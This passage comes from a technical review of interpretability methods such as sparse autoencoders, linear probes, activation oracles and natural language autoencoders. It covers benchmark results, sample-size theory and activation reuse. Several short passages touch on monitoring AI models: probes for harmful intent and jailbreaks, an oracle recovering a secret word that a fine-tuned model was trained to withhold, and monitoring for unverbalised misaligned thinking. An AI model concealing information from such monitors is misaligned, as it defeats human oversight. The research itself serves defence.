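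The ordinary methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have given SAEs more chances to score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each dataset by its validation score, as a practitioner would, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They then compared the two choices on held-out examples.

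With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement at any training set size tested, from 2 to 1,024 examples, or at any share of positives tested, from 5 to 95 percent. Noisy labels make the validation scores unreliable too, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half the labels, and the SAE probe did no better.

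SAE probes also generalized worse to texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

These results make it hard to justify training an SAE only to reduce the number of labels needed. Even at the maximum length and number of prompts, training all 113 sets of probes would take forward passes on about 120 million tokens, roughly 3 percent of the data used to train one of the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs. Wider SAEs didn't help much. Better SAEs might, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness in tasks like these.

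An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. That study took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the maximum on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when the baseline could also combine tokens, by learning which ones to attend to, so much of the apparent gain came from reading more activations per text.

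Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on prompts from a different distribution, including new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

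### Detecting and steering with 144 examples

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts for less than $0.00006 each, and all the concepts shared a pool of negative texts.

They scored detection by AUC. To test steering, they added a multiple of the learned direction to the activations while the model wrote a response. A language model then rated how well the response included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score combines these three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

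| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. It needs no more texts than the other methods, but each example takes more compute because every training step sends gradients back through part of the language model.

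Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from choosing latents by their published descriptions. Choosing a latent with the same 144 texts that the other methods used raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the benchmark is weak evidence that 72 positive examples suffice for a subtle concept with no telltale vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also made detection harder by adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1 percent of the test texts were positive, and the ranking of methods hardly changed.

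A direction that detects a concept well can still steer the model poorly. The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well, possibly because a probe can improve its predictions by using directions that cancel noise, even if adding those directions to an activation doesn't help express the concept.

Wu and colleagues also varied the training set for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144 texts, using ten concepts and three random seeds. Scores at the earlier layers rose with more texts and then levelled off, while detection in the 9B model showed no clear trend. The full 144 texts cost about $0.008 per concept, so data for the 16,000 concepts in their largest collection would cost roughly $130. If each positive text had 100 tokens, the positive texts for all 16,000 concepts would total about 115 million tokens, a small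 fraction of the data usually used to train an SAE.

SAEs have since done better at steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, and their results came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with less compute. LoRA had scored 0.615 in the original study, against 0.165 for SAEs. The directions in existing dictionaries were evidently more useful than their descriptions had suggested. But the improvement relied on supervision, so it doesn't restore SAEs' advantage of working without labels.

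### Concepts nobody thought to label

Defenders of unsupervised methods can accept all these results and still argue that the tests leave out the step of finding concepts. Researchers can only train a probe for a concept that someone has already named, and the hardest part of studying a model may be finding out what to look for. *AxBench*, where supervised methods beat SAEs, took its 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope's SAE latents.

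Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence for this reply in their own datasets. One of these, CoLA, is an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a million-latent SAE seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation did not match the label turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

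In another dataset, a latent active mainly on full stops separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. This was an accident of formatting. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often.

In both cases the team later found that logistic regression could have led them to the same discovery. For the AI-text dataset, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, far less than a typical SAE takes to train, and saw that it responded most to punctuation. Still, they noticed these problems because they were looking at SAE latents, and public SAEs already come with tools for inspecting them.

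An SAE may also miss many concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. If this carries over to language models, an SAE can suggest hypotheses but can't establish that a concept is absent.

Researchers may be able to get hypotheses from individual neurons without training an SAE or other dictionary, though they would still need activations to see what each neuron responds to. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that individual neurons in large language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports that Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones.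 The article accepts the work as important but calls parts of it overstated, and it disputes comparisons with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent because the two measurements differ.

### Training a model to describe activations

Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Once an oracle is trained, researchers can ask it new questions without collecting new labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to get a user to guess a secret word without saying it, and an oracle identified the word from the model's activations.

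*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a standard training mixture with three parts: questions and answers called LatentQA, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations. The last part needs no labelling because the answers are already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles with narrow training could already generalise well, and that each added kind of training data improved them further. A data budget for this method should therefore specify the variety of tasks as well as the number of activations.

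More examples of the same kind may not fix the method's main weakness. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Its answers would then be correct but reveal nothing about how the model processed the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends a better question set, text that the studied model wrote itself, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better unlabelled training task.

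Supervised oracles can only learn from cases where researchers know what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided this restriction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As in an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error, but text replaces the sparse latents.

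The pair cannot start from scratch, because an untrained describer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each activation and trained both models on the summaries, which brought explained variance to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning on general text, without further summaries, then raised it to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount.

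Training a describer takes far more compute per activation than training an SAE. In an illustrative case, a describer the size of Llama-3.1 8B writes eight 100-token candidate descriptions for every activation. Writing the candidates takes about 11 trillion operations and learning from them about 34 trillion, not counting the second model. Producing the activation at layer 15 takes only 7 billion, over 6,000 times less, so saving forward passes of the studied model would barely reduce the total. At the H100 rate used earlier, a million activations would keep one chip busy for at least 25 hours, and a billion would take about a thousand times as long.

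Researchers have already used the method to discover something that nobody had prepared labels for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to malformed training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also found that descriptions often contain false details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty, so even a striking description needs to be checked by other means.

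### Monitoring a known behaviour or investigating an unknown one

Two of the largest interpretability teams have changed what they want these methods to do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain fully how they work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

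Monitoring and investigation call for different data. A monitor usually targets a behaviour that has already been named, so a supervised probe is the natural first choice. The hard part is finding enough real positive examples, because serious misbehaviour is rare and staged examples may look different from real ones. An investigator who doesn't yet know the cause has nothing to label, and so has more reason to put resources into an SAE or a natural language autoencoder.

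The compute needed to run each method widens the difference. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, and checking one Llama activation with a linear probe adds about 8,000 operations. Encoding it with a 16k SAE adds about 134 million, and writing a 100-token description with a model of Llama's size adds about 1.4 trillion. A probe can therefore check every token a model processes, while written descriptions are practical only for a small selection of tokens.

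## What theory says about the number of samples

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, and mathematicians had studied how many samples it needs before anyone trained SAEs on language models. They usually assume that each observation is a sparse weighted sum of unknown directions, often with some noise, and the task is to recover the directions. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions, their results imply sample sizes from about 4,000 activations to more than 10¹⁶. The results define success differently, and most rely on assumptions that don't hold for real activations.

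### How often a rare feature turns up

A feature active on a fraction p of tokens is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U. In 20 million such activations, a feature active on one token in a million should appear about 20 times, and the chance of missing it is about two in a billion. A feature active on one token in 10 million should appear only about twice, and the chance of missing it is 14 percent.

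One occurrence shows a feature's direction mixed with everything else active on that token, so a sensible target is some larger number of occurrences, m. The count for one feature roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean pU, so the chance of falling short is

P(fewer than m) = Σ e^(−pU) (pU)^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to m − 1.

The chance that at least one of F features falls short is at most the sum of their separate chances. To see every feature m times with probability 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to push this quantity below δ/F for the rarest feature. When m is 1, the condition becomes

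U ≥ ln(F/δ) / p.

The table applies the rule to features that are each active on one token in a million, with a 95 percent chance of success.

| Occurrences wanted | One feature | All of 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million activations | 13 million |
| 10 | 16 million | 31 million |
| 100 | 117 million | 152 million |

Rarity matters much more than the number of features. Halving p doubles the number of activations needed, but doubling the number of features adds less than a million activations to the top row. When the target is 100 occurrences, covering 16,384 features takes only 30 percent more data than covering one.

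The requirement is far smaller if all features are equally common. If s of the F features are active on each token, p is s/F, and seeing every feature once takes about (F/s) ln(F/δ) activations. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) cites this coupon-collector rule as a limit on any learning method. With 16,384 features and 50 active at a time, the rule gives about 4,200 activations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than if each feature were active on one token in a million.

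Real features vary in frequency. Suppose their frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one token in a thousand to one in a million, the range that Bricken and colleagues reported. With 20 million activations, 23 percent of the features would be expected to occur fewer than 100 times each. With 2 million, the share would be 57 percent.

### Guarantees about reconstruction

A dictionary that reconstructs its training data well might do worse on new data. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, bounded the difference. They assumed independent activations of length 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most λ. With high probability, the average error on new activations then exceeds the training error by no more than about

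√( dD ln(4λ√U) / 2U ),

where d is the activation length and D the number of directions. The product dD is the number of values in the dictionary, so a larger dictionary needs proportionally more data for the same guarantee. Halving the gap takes about four times as much.

*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) extends this kind of bound to many other penalties and constraints, and to some data not of fixed length. The gap again shrinks like √(log U / U). The bounds hold for every allowed dictionary at once, so the dictionary with the lowest training loss is within twice the gap of the best possible one, and the bounds still apply when training stops at an imperfect solution.

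The theorem gives a number of activations that is always enough, even for the least favourable data, and practical training can need far fewer. For 16,384 directions of length 4,096, with λ set to 10, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 takes about 54 billion activations. (For comparison, leaving every weight at zero gives an error of 1.) Ghosh and colleagues got close to their reference SAE's reconstruction with 5 million activations. Vainsencher and colleagues also proved a faster rate, proportional to 1/U, but its constants include 480², so it doesn't help at this scale.

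Even a tight bound of this kind would not show that an SAE had found the model's features, because it compares one dictionary's error on two sets of data without using the true feature directions. Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs both and is sparser than two separate latents, so training on more data of the same kind would never favor separating them.

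Korznikov and colleagues observed the gap between reconstruction and recovery in synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common, so the information was present in the data, and whether training found it depended on the choice of SAE.

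### Guarantees about recovering the directions

Recovery theorems are about the distance between the learned directions and the true ones. The sample sizes they give seem to contradict each other, but a short calculation explains much of the discrepancy.

Let R be the ratio of signal energy to noise energy in an activation. If s equally strong directions are active at a time, one occurrence reveals a direction with a squared error of about s/R, supposing the learner already knows which directions are active and how strongly. Each direction occurs about Us/D times. Averaging over those occurrences gives a squared error per direction of

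(s/R) / (Us/D) = D / (UR).

The total error over all D directions is D²/(UR). The number of activations must therefore grow in proportion to D to keep the average error fixed, and in proportion to D² to keep the total error fixed.

*Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2014) proves that when the number of active directions stays constant, no method can push the worst-case total squared error below a constant times D²/U. This suggests that about D² samples are necessary. The proof starts from a large set of different dictionaries that produce similar data. A method with a small enough error could be used to identify which dictionary produced a sample, but a sample that is too small does not contain enough information to do this.

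The 2014 theorem assumes independent samples with Gaussian noise, Gaussian weights and a random choice of active directions, each equally likely. It also assumes that the learner already knows the dictionary to within a total squared error of 1/D. The limit therefore also applies to learners without this knowledge, but the theorem covers only very small errors. In their 2015 paper, Jung and colleagues removed the restriction to small errors and again found that the required number of samples grows with D² for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. They also showed that a simple thresholding method can match the limit in the special case where the directions are nearly perpendicular and roughly known in advance, and every active weight is 1 or −1.

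The number of activations needed depends heavily on how error is measured. Suppose there are 16,384 directions, with 50 active at a time and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. By the averaging calculation, reaching an average squared error of 0.1 per direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.95 with the truth, takes about 41,000 activations. Reaching a total squared error of 0.1, summed over all directions, takes about 670 million and requires a typical cosine of 0.999997. Hardly any use of an SAE requires that much accuracy.

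Each direction occurs 125 times in the 41,000 activations. If 125 occurrences are also enough for a feature active on one token in a million, learning its direction takes about 125 million activations. This estimate is still optimistic, because an SAE has to infer which features are active while it learns their directions.

Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, found that the number of samples required grows only linearly with D, even for perfect recovery. They studied an ideal learner that is given the probability distributions behind the data and has unlimited computing power. They assumed that the data contain no noise, that the activation length grows in proportion to the dictionary size, and that the fraction of active directions stays constant. They measured error as an average per entry.

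Counting equations gives the same threshold. Each activation supplies d numbers but adds s unknown weights, which leaves d − s numbers to help pin down the dD entries of the dictionary. The equations match the unknowns when

U = dD / (d − s).

For d = 4,096, D = 16,384 and s = 50, this is about 16,600 activations. Sakata and Kabashima derived the result with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Their analysis also suggests that an efficient algorithm might work with linearly many samples if the data are sparse enough. The result depends heavily on the assumption that features are equally common. A feature active on one token in a million would have a 98 percent chance of being absent from 16,600 activations.

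Other theorems give a sufficient number of samples for a particular method. Both papers by Jung and colleagues cite one that covers noisy data and dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. With about D³d samples, the usual L1-penalised loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ samples in the running example. The result doesn't show that fewer samples would fail, or that training would reach that minimum.

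Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, analysed an efficient algorithm that, ignoring logarithmic factors, needs about d samples when around √d directions are active and at most d⁴ when the number active is nearly proportional to d. When d is 4,096, √d is 64, so an SAE with 50 to 100 active latents is close to the case that needs about d samples. The proof assumes no noise, nearly perpendicular directions, active directions chosen at random, and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

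For the same dictionary of 16,384 directions, the results compare as follows.

| Goal | Growth, ignoring logarithms | Activations | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| See every direction once | D/s | 4,200 | Minimum for any method |
| Recover every direction exactly, without noise | D | 16,600 | Threshold for an ideal learner |
| Average squared error of 0.1 per direction | D | 41,000 | Averaging estimate |
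| Total squared error of 0.1 | D² | 670 million | Averaging estimate |
| Error on new data within 0.1 of training error | dD | 54 billion | Always enough |
| A local minimum near the true dictionary | D³d | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Enough, up to a constant |

The first four rows of the table assume that all features are equally common. None of the figures is a recommended budget. The table shows that a claim such as "linear in the number of features" means little without a stated error measure and assumptions.

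### A recovery theorem for an SAE

The classical theorems mostly concern ideal learners or algorithms that interpretability researchers don't use. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a recovery theorem for a method of training SAEs. It models the data as X = HV, where each row of V is a feature's direction and each row of H holds the non-negative strengths of the few features active on one token.

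Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent is active. Each latent has a bias, an offset that makes it easier or harder to activate. Gradient training updates the other parameters, while a separate rule adjusts the bias based on the latent's recent activity. The rule lowers the bias if the latent has been active more often than its target. It raises the bias if the latent has been active on fewer than about one activation in a million, so that the latent does not stop activating altogether. The full version divides the latents into groups, each with half the target frequency of the group before, so that some latents can learn common features and others rare ones.

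For the proof, Chen and colleagues simplified this to one group with a fixed bias and randomly chosen Gaussian directions. The theorem guarantees that, under several conditions, every feature will have a latent that points in almost exactly the same direction as the feature.

The SAE must be wide enough. If F is the number of features and q the target frequency, the width has to be roughly at least

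D ≥ F (1/q)^(1/h²),

where h measures how strong a feature tends to be when it is active. If s features of equal strength are active on each token, 1/h² equals s, so the required width grows exponentially with s. With 384 features, three active at a time and a target of 0.01, the formula demands 384 million latents. In simulations, no more than three times as many latents as features was enough. The proof treats the latents as if they learned independently, so it relies on some of them starting close to each feature by luck. In actual training, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, which pushes the other latents towards something else.

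The features must also be balanced. Each must occur nearly as often as the most common feature, within a factor that grows only as a power of log F, and be strong enough in a reasonable share of its occurrences.

Chen and colleagues tested the balance condition by training an SAE with 1,024 latents on synthetic data with 384 features in 100 dimensions, where half the features were rarer than the rest. With a single target frequency, the SAE recovered considerably fewer of the rare features once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With several target frequencies, it still learned a good portion of them when they occurred less than a tenth as often.

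Since three features were active on each sample, a rare feature at a tenth of the common frequency would still occur about once in 700 samples, which is common for a feature in a language model. The rare features were probably lost because the latents learned more frequent ones instead, rather than because the data contained too few examples. A researcher who wants rare features may therefore need a different training method as well as more activations. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

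One of the theorem's conditions implies a minimum number of occurrences for a feature, although the theorem does not state a minimum number of activations. For any two features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also contain the other must be much smaller than 1/√F. A feature that shares even one token with another must therefore occur far more than √F times, because one shared token in √F occurrences is already a share of 1/√F. With 16,384 features, √F is 128, so a feature that occurs once per million activations requires far more than 128 million activations, about the same scale as the averaging estimate for noisy data.

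### Where real activations break the assumptions

**A feature's active tokens come in bursts.** The coverage formula and the recovery theorems assume independent samples or randomly scattered features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million overall, but always on ten tokens in the same passage. A collection of 20 million activations still contains two active tokens on average, but only 0.2 passages with the feature, so the chance of missing it is 82 percent instead of the 14 percent expected with independent samples. For a feature active on one token in a million, the same clustering raises the chance from almost nothing to 14 percent.

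**Features occur together.** Chen and colleagues' co-occurrence condition requires each feature to share much less than 1/√F of its occurrences with any other, where F is the number of features. With 16,384 features, 1/√F is about 0.8 percent. Ordinary language easily violates this condition. If a model has one feature for French text and another for French legal text, every occurrence of the legal feature is also an occurrence of the French one. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the largest overlap approached 1/√F, or about 6 percent.

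**Directions overlap.** Most of the guarantees hold only if the directions are close to perpendicular, at least in small groups. Vainsencher and colleagues' bound for a fixed number of active directions, k, requires each direction's overlaps with any k − 1 others to add up to less than 1. Even random directions fail this condition at realistic sizes. For k = 50, with 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 49 largest overlaps with any one direction add up to about 2.5.

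*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that overlap between features can make an SAE's estimates of their strengths wrong even with unlimited data. In one example, two features point in exactly opposite directions and are active together with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving an activation of 0.2 along the first direction. The SAE assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. More data could not change this, because the activation is identical to one in which only the first feature is weakly active.

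Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. But the dictionary in their solution contains the correct directions, and the errors are in the feature strengths computed from each activation. Their model also omits biases, which can filter out some weak interference. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt an SAE's output on a given token than to doubt that it can learn the right dictionary.

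**Some features need more than one direction.** In Mistral-7B, an open language model, the representations of the months form a ring in calendar order. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports that moving an activation around this ring changes the model's predictions about months. No single direction can describe a ring, so an SAE tends to split it among several latents, each covering one part.

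Splitting can raise the data requirement quickly. If a feature varies over r dimensions and only one latent may be active for it, the number of latents required to keep the relative error below ε grows at least like (1/ε)^(r − 1). With an error of 10 percent and the unspecified constant set to 1, that is 10 latents for a ring and 1,000 for a feature with four dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that giving each of N such latents at least one example, with probability 1 − δ, takes at least

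(N − 1) ln( N(1 − δ)/δ )

activations. For 1,000 latents and a 95 percent chance, this is about 9,800 activations that contain the feature. If the feature is active on one token in 10,000, the collection needs about 98 million activations in total.

They propose learning all r dimensions as one group, which by their bound takes a number of activations that grows only as r² at a fixed error. With four dimensions, an error of 10 percent and an activation length of 4,096, that bound is about 2.5 million activations, compared with 9,800 for separate latents. The group bound becomes the lower of the two only at about seven dimensions. Because the group bound is a sufficient number and the figure for separate latents is a minimum, this comparison doesn't show that groups need more data in practice. It also doesn't establish that they save data for rings.

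An SAE is not forced to split a multidimensional feature if it can use as many active latents as the feature has dimensions. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic tests, a TopK SAE spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents when k, the limit on active latents per activation, was 64, and over about 650 when k was 32. A four-dimensional feature stayed at about eight latents under both limits. A very small k can therefore increase the number of latents that need examples.

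### When two SAEs should agree

A direction is identifiable if the data determine it, so that different training runs have to find the same direction. More data helps only if the direction is identifiable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this property without assuming that anyone knows the true features. It defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two separate runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and active latents, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

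Nelson and colleagues proved that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well, yet activate different latents on the same inputs. This happens with dictionaries in which several combinations of directions produce similar sums.

They then gave conditions that rule it out. The main one adapts the restricted isometry property, a standard condition in the theory of sparse signals. Take two random activations and pool the latents active on either. For every set of weights z on those latents, the dictionary W must satisfy

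(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, which means that the pooled directions are almost perpendicular. The original property has to hold for every possible small group of latents, and there are far too many groups to check. This version covers only groups that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it from samples. Latents must also appear in varied combinations, with no two always active together. When these conditions hold and reconstruction error is close to zero, two SAEs must nearly agree.

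Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. They let latents take negative values, penalised overlap between directions used together, and gave the encoder several steps to choose its latents. Every SAE had 4,096 latents. The table shows how well separate runs agreed on synthetic data with independent random directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. "Cosine" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Shared" is the number of latents active in both SAEs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

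| SAE | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: shared | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With several encoding steps as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full version was almost perfectly reproducible. TopK scored low there partly because the synthetic weights could be negative, which a TopK latent's could not. On Pythia, the full version reconstructed activations best but was the least consistent across runs. The overlap penalty made the directions closer to perpendicular, as intended, but the runs became slightly less consistent.

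A shortage of activations probably doesn't explain the Pythia results. Each SAE trained on 512 million activations without repeats, or 125,000 per latent, far more than the linear rules require when features are equally common. Some latents for very rare features may still have had too few examples. But Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability of their full version mainly to optimisation, meaning that separate runs reach different solutions even though the SAE could represent a better one.

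## Fresh activations versus repeated ones

An SAE often needs more than one pass over the stored activations because gradient training moves in small steps. The researcher can either run the language model on more text to get fresh activations or train on the stored ones again. Reusing activations saves forward passes and disk space, but the SAE can't learn features that are missing from the stored set.

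Early work differed on whether to reuse activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used each of their 8 billion activations only once and called this important for the best results. The same year, Cunningham and colleagues made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations, and ten passes for the dictionaries in one of their main comparisons. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports basing the number of passes on how much data was available, with one pass over about 266 million per-token activations, but three passes (about 4.7 million samples) when each sample was an average over a whole chat turn.

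### How small the stored set can be

Koriagin and colleagues tested replay by fixing the number of presentations, N, and varying the number of unique activations, U. They ran web text through Llama-3.1 8B, took activations at layer 15, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents per token. They used four SAE widths, from 16k to 128k, and three values of N: 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion. For each of the twelve combinations of width and N, they trained eight SAEs, 96 in total, with U ranging from N/128 to N. At the largest N, training ranged from a single pass over 1.28 billion activations to 128 passes over 10 million.

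All eight SAEs in a group went through the same number of updates, so differences in their explained variance reflect the variety of the data, not the length of training. With 128 million presentations, increasing the number of unique activations from 1 million to 128 million raised explained variance from 0.580 to 0.639 at a width of 16k and from 0.586 to 0.665 at 64k. With only 1 million unique activations, quadrupling the width raised explained variance by just 0.006.

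As the stored set grew, explained variance rose quickly and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues count a set as having reached the plateau if its explained variance is within 0.005 of the best in its group. They report the smallest tested set that meets this threshold and the next size up. The table shows their results for 1.28 billion presentations.

| Width | Best explained variance | Unique activations at the plateau | Passes | Disk space |
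|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 64–32 | 153–305 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 32–16 | 305–610 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 16–8 | 0.60–1.19 TiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 8–4 | 1.19–2.38 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. The number of unique activations at which the plateau occurs grows in proportion to width, at roughly 1,200 per latent for the lower figures. By contrast, the total number of tokens Gao and colleagues needed for convergence grew more slowly than width.

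The plateau also depends on N when training is short. With 128 million presentations, the 128k SAE levelled off at only 16 million unique activations, but its best explained variance was 0.673, compared with 0.720 after ten times as much training. It hadn't trained long enough to benefit from more varied data. At 640 million presentations, the three narrower SAEs had the same plateaus as at 1.28 billion.

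Koriagin and colleagues report an 8-fold to 64-fold reduction in storage. That ratio is N/U, the number of training activations including repeats divided by the number of distinct ones, so it grows with N even if the extra training barely helps. For the 16k SAE, doubling N from 640 million to 1.28 billion doubled the reduction from 32-fold to 64-fold but raised the best explained variance only from 0.6522 to 0.6530. The SAE needed 20 million distinct activations both times, and that number is more useful for planning than the ratio.

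The quoted savings are also based on the smallest set that qualified. Each point in the grid is a single training run, so a borderline set could fall outside the plateau with a different random seed. Using the next tested size up reduces this risk somewhat but halves the saving.

### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the test at a width of 32k on layers 5 and 25 of Llama and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Explained variance levelled off every time, at values from 0.697 for Llama's layer 25 to 0.796 for the smallest Qwen model. With 640 million presentations, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million unique activations to reach the plateau.

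Python code again needed 40 million activations. Mathematical text needed 80 million. With 40 million, the mathematics SAE scored 0.6608, against 0.6673 with no replay, and this shortfall of 0.0065 was slightly more than the 0.005 allowed.

The choice of 0.005 is itself arbitrary, so the team also tried stricter and looser tolerances. These are the smallest qualifying sets of web-text activations at 640 million presentations:

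| Width | Within 0.0025 | Within 0.005 | Within 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 40 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 32k | 80 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| 64k | 80 million | 80 million | 40 million |
| 128k | 160 million | 80 million | 40 million |

Halving or doubling the tolerance never changed the result by more than a factor of two. Sparsity could have a larger effect, but every run in the main grid used 32 active latents.

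### What a repeated activation is worth

Koriagin and colleagues predicted the results of untried runs with a formula borrowed from language-model training. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* to estimate how much fresh text would be as useful as a given amount of repeated text. Applied to activations, the formula converts U and N into an effective count, the number of fresh activations that would supposedly be equally useful.

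Let R = N/U − 1 be the number of repeats after the first pass. Suppose that the value of each repeat declines exponentially, so that the r-th is worth e^(−r/R\*) of a fresh pass. Adding up these values from 0 to R, as an integral, gives

N_eff = U [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))].

The constant R\* determines how quickly repeated data loses value. When R is much smaller than R\*, the effective count is close to N and repeated data is nearly as good as fresh data. When R is much larger, the effective count approaches U(1 + R\*), and further passes add almost nothing.

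The effective count then enters a law for explained variance (EV), which Koriagin and colleagues fitted to all 96 runs:

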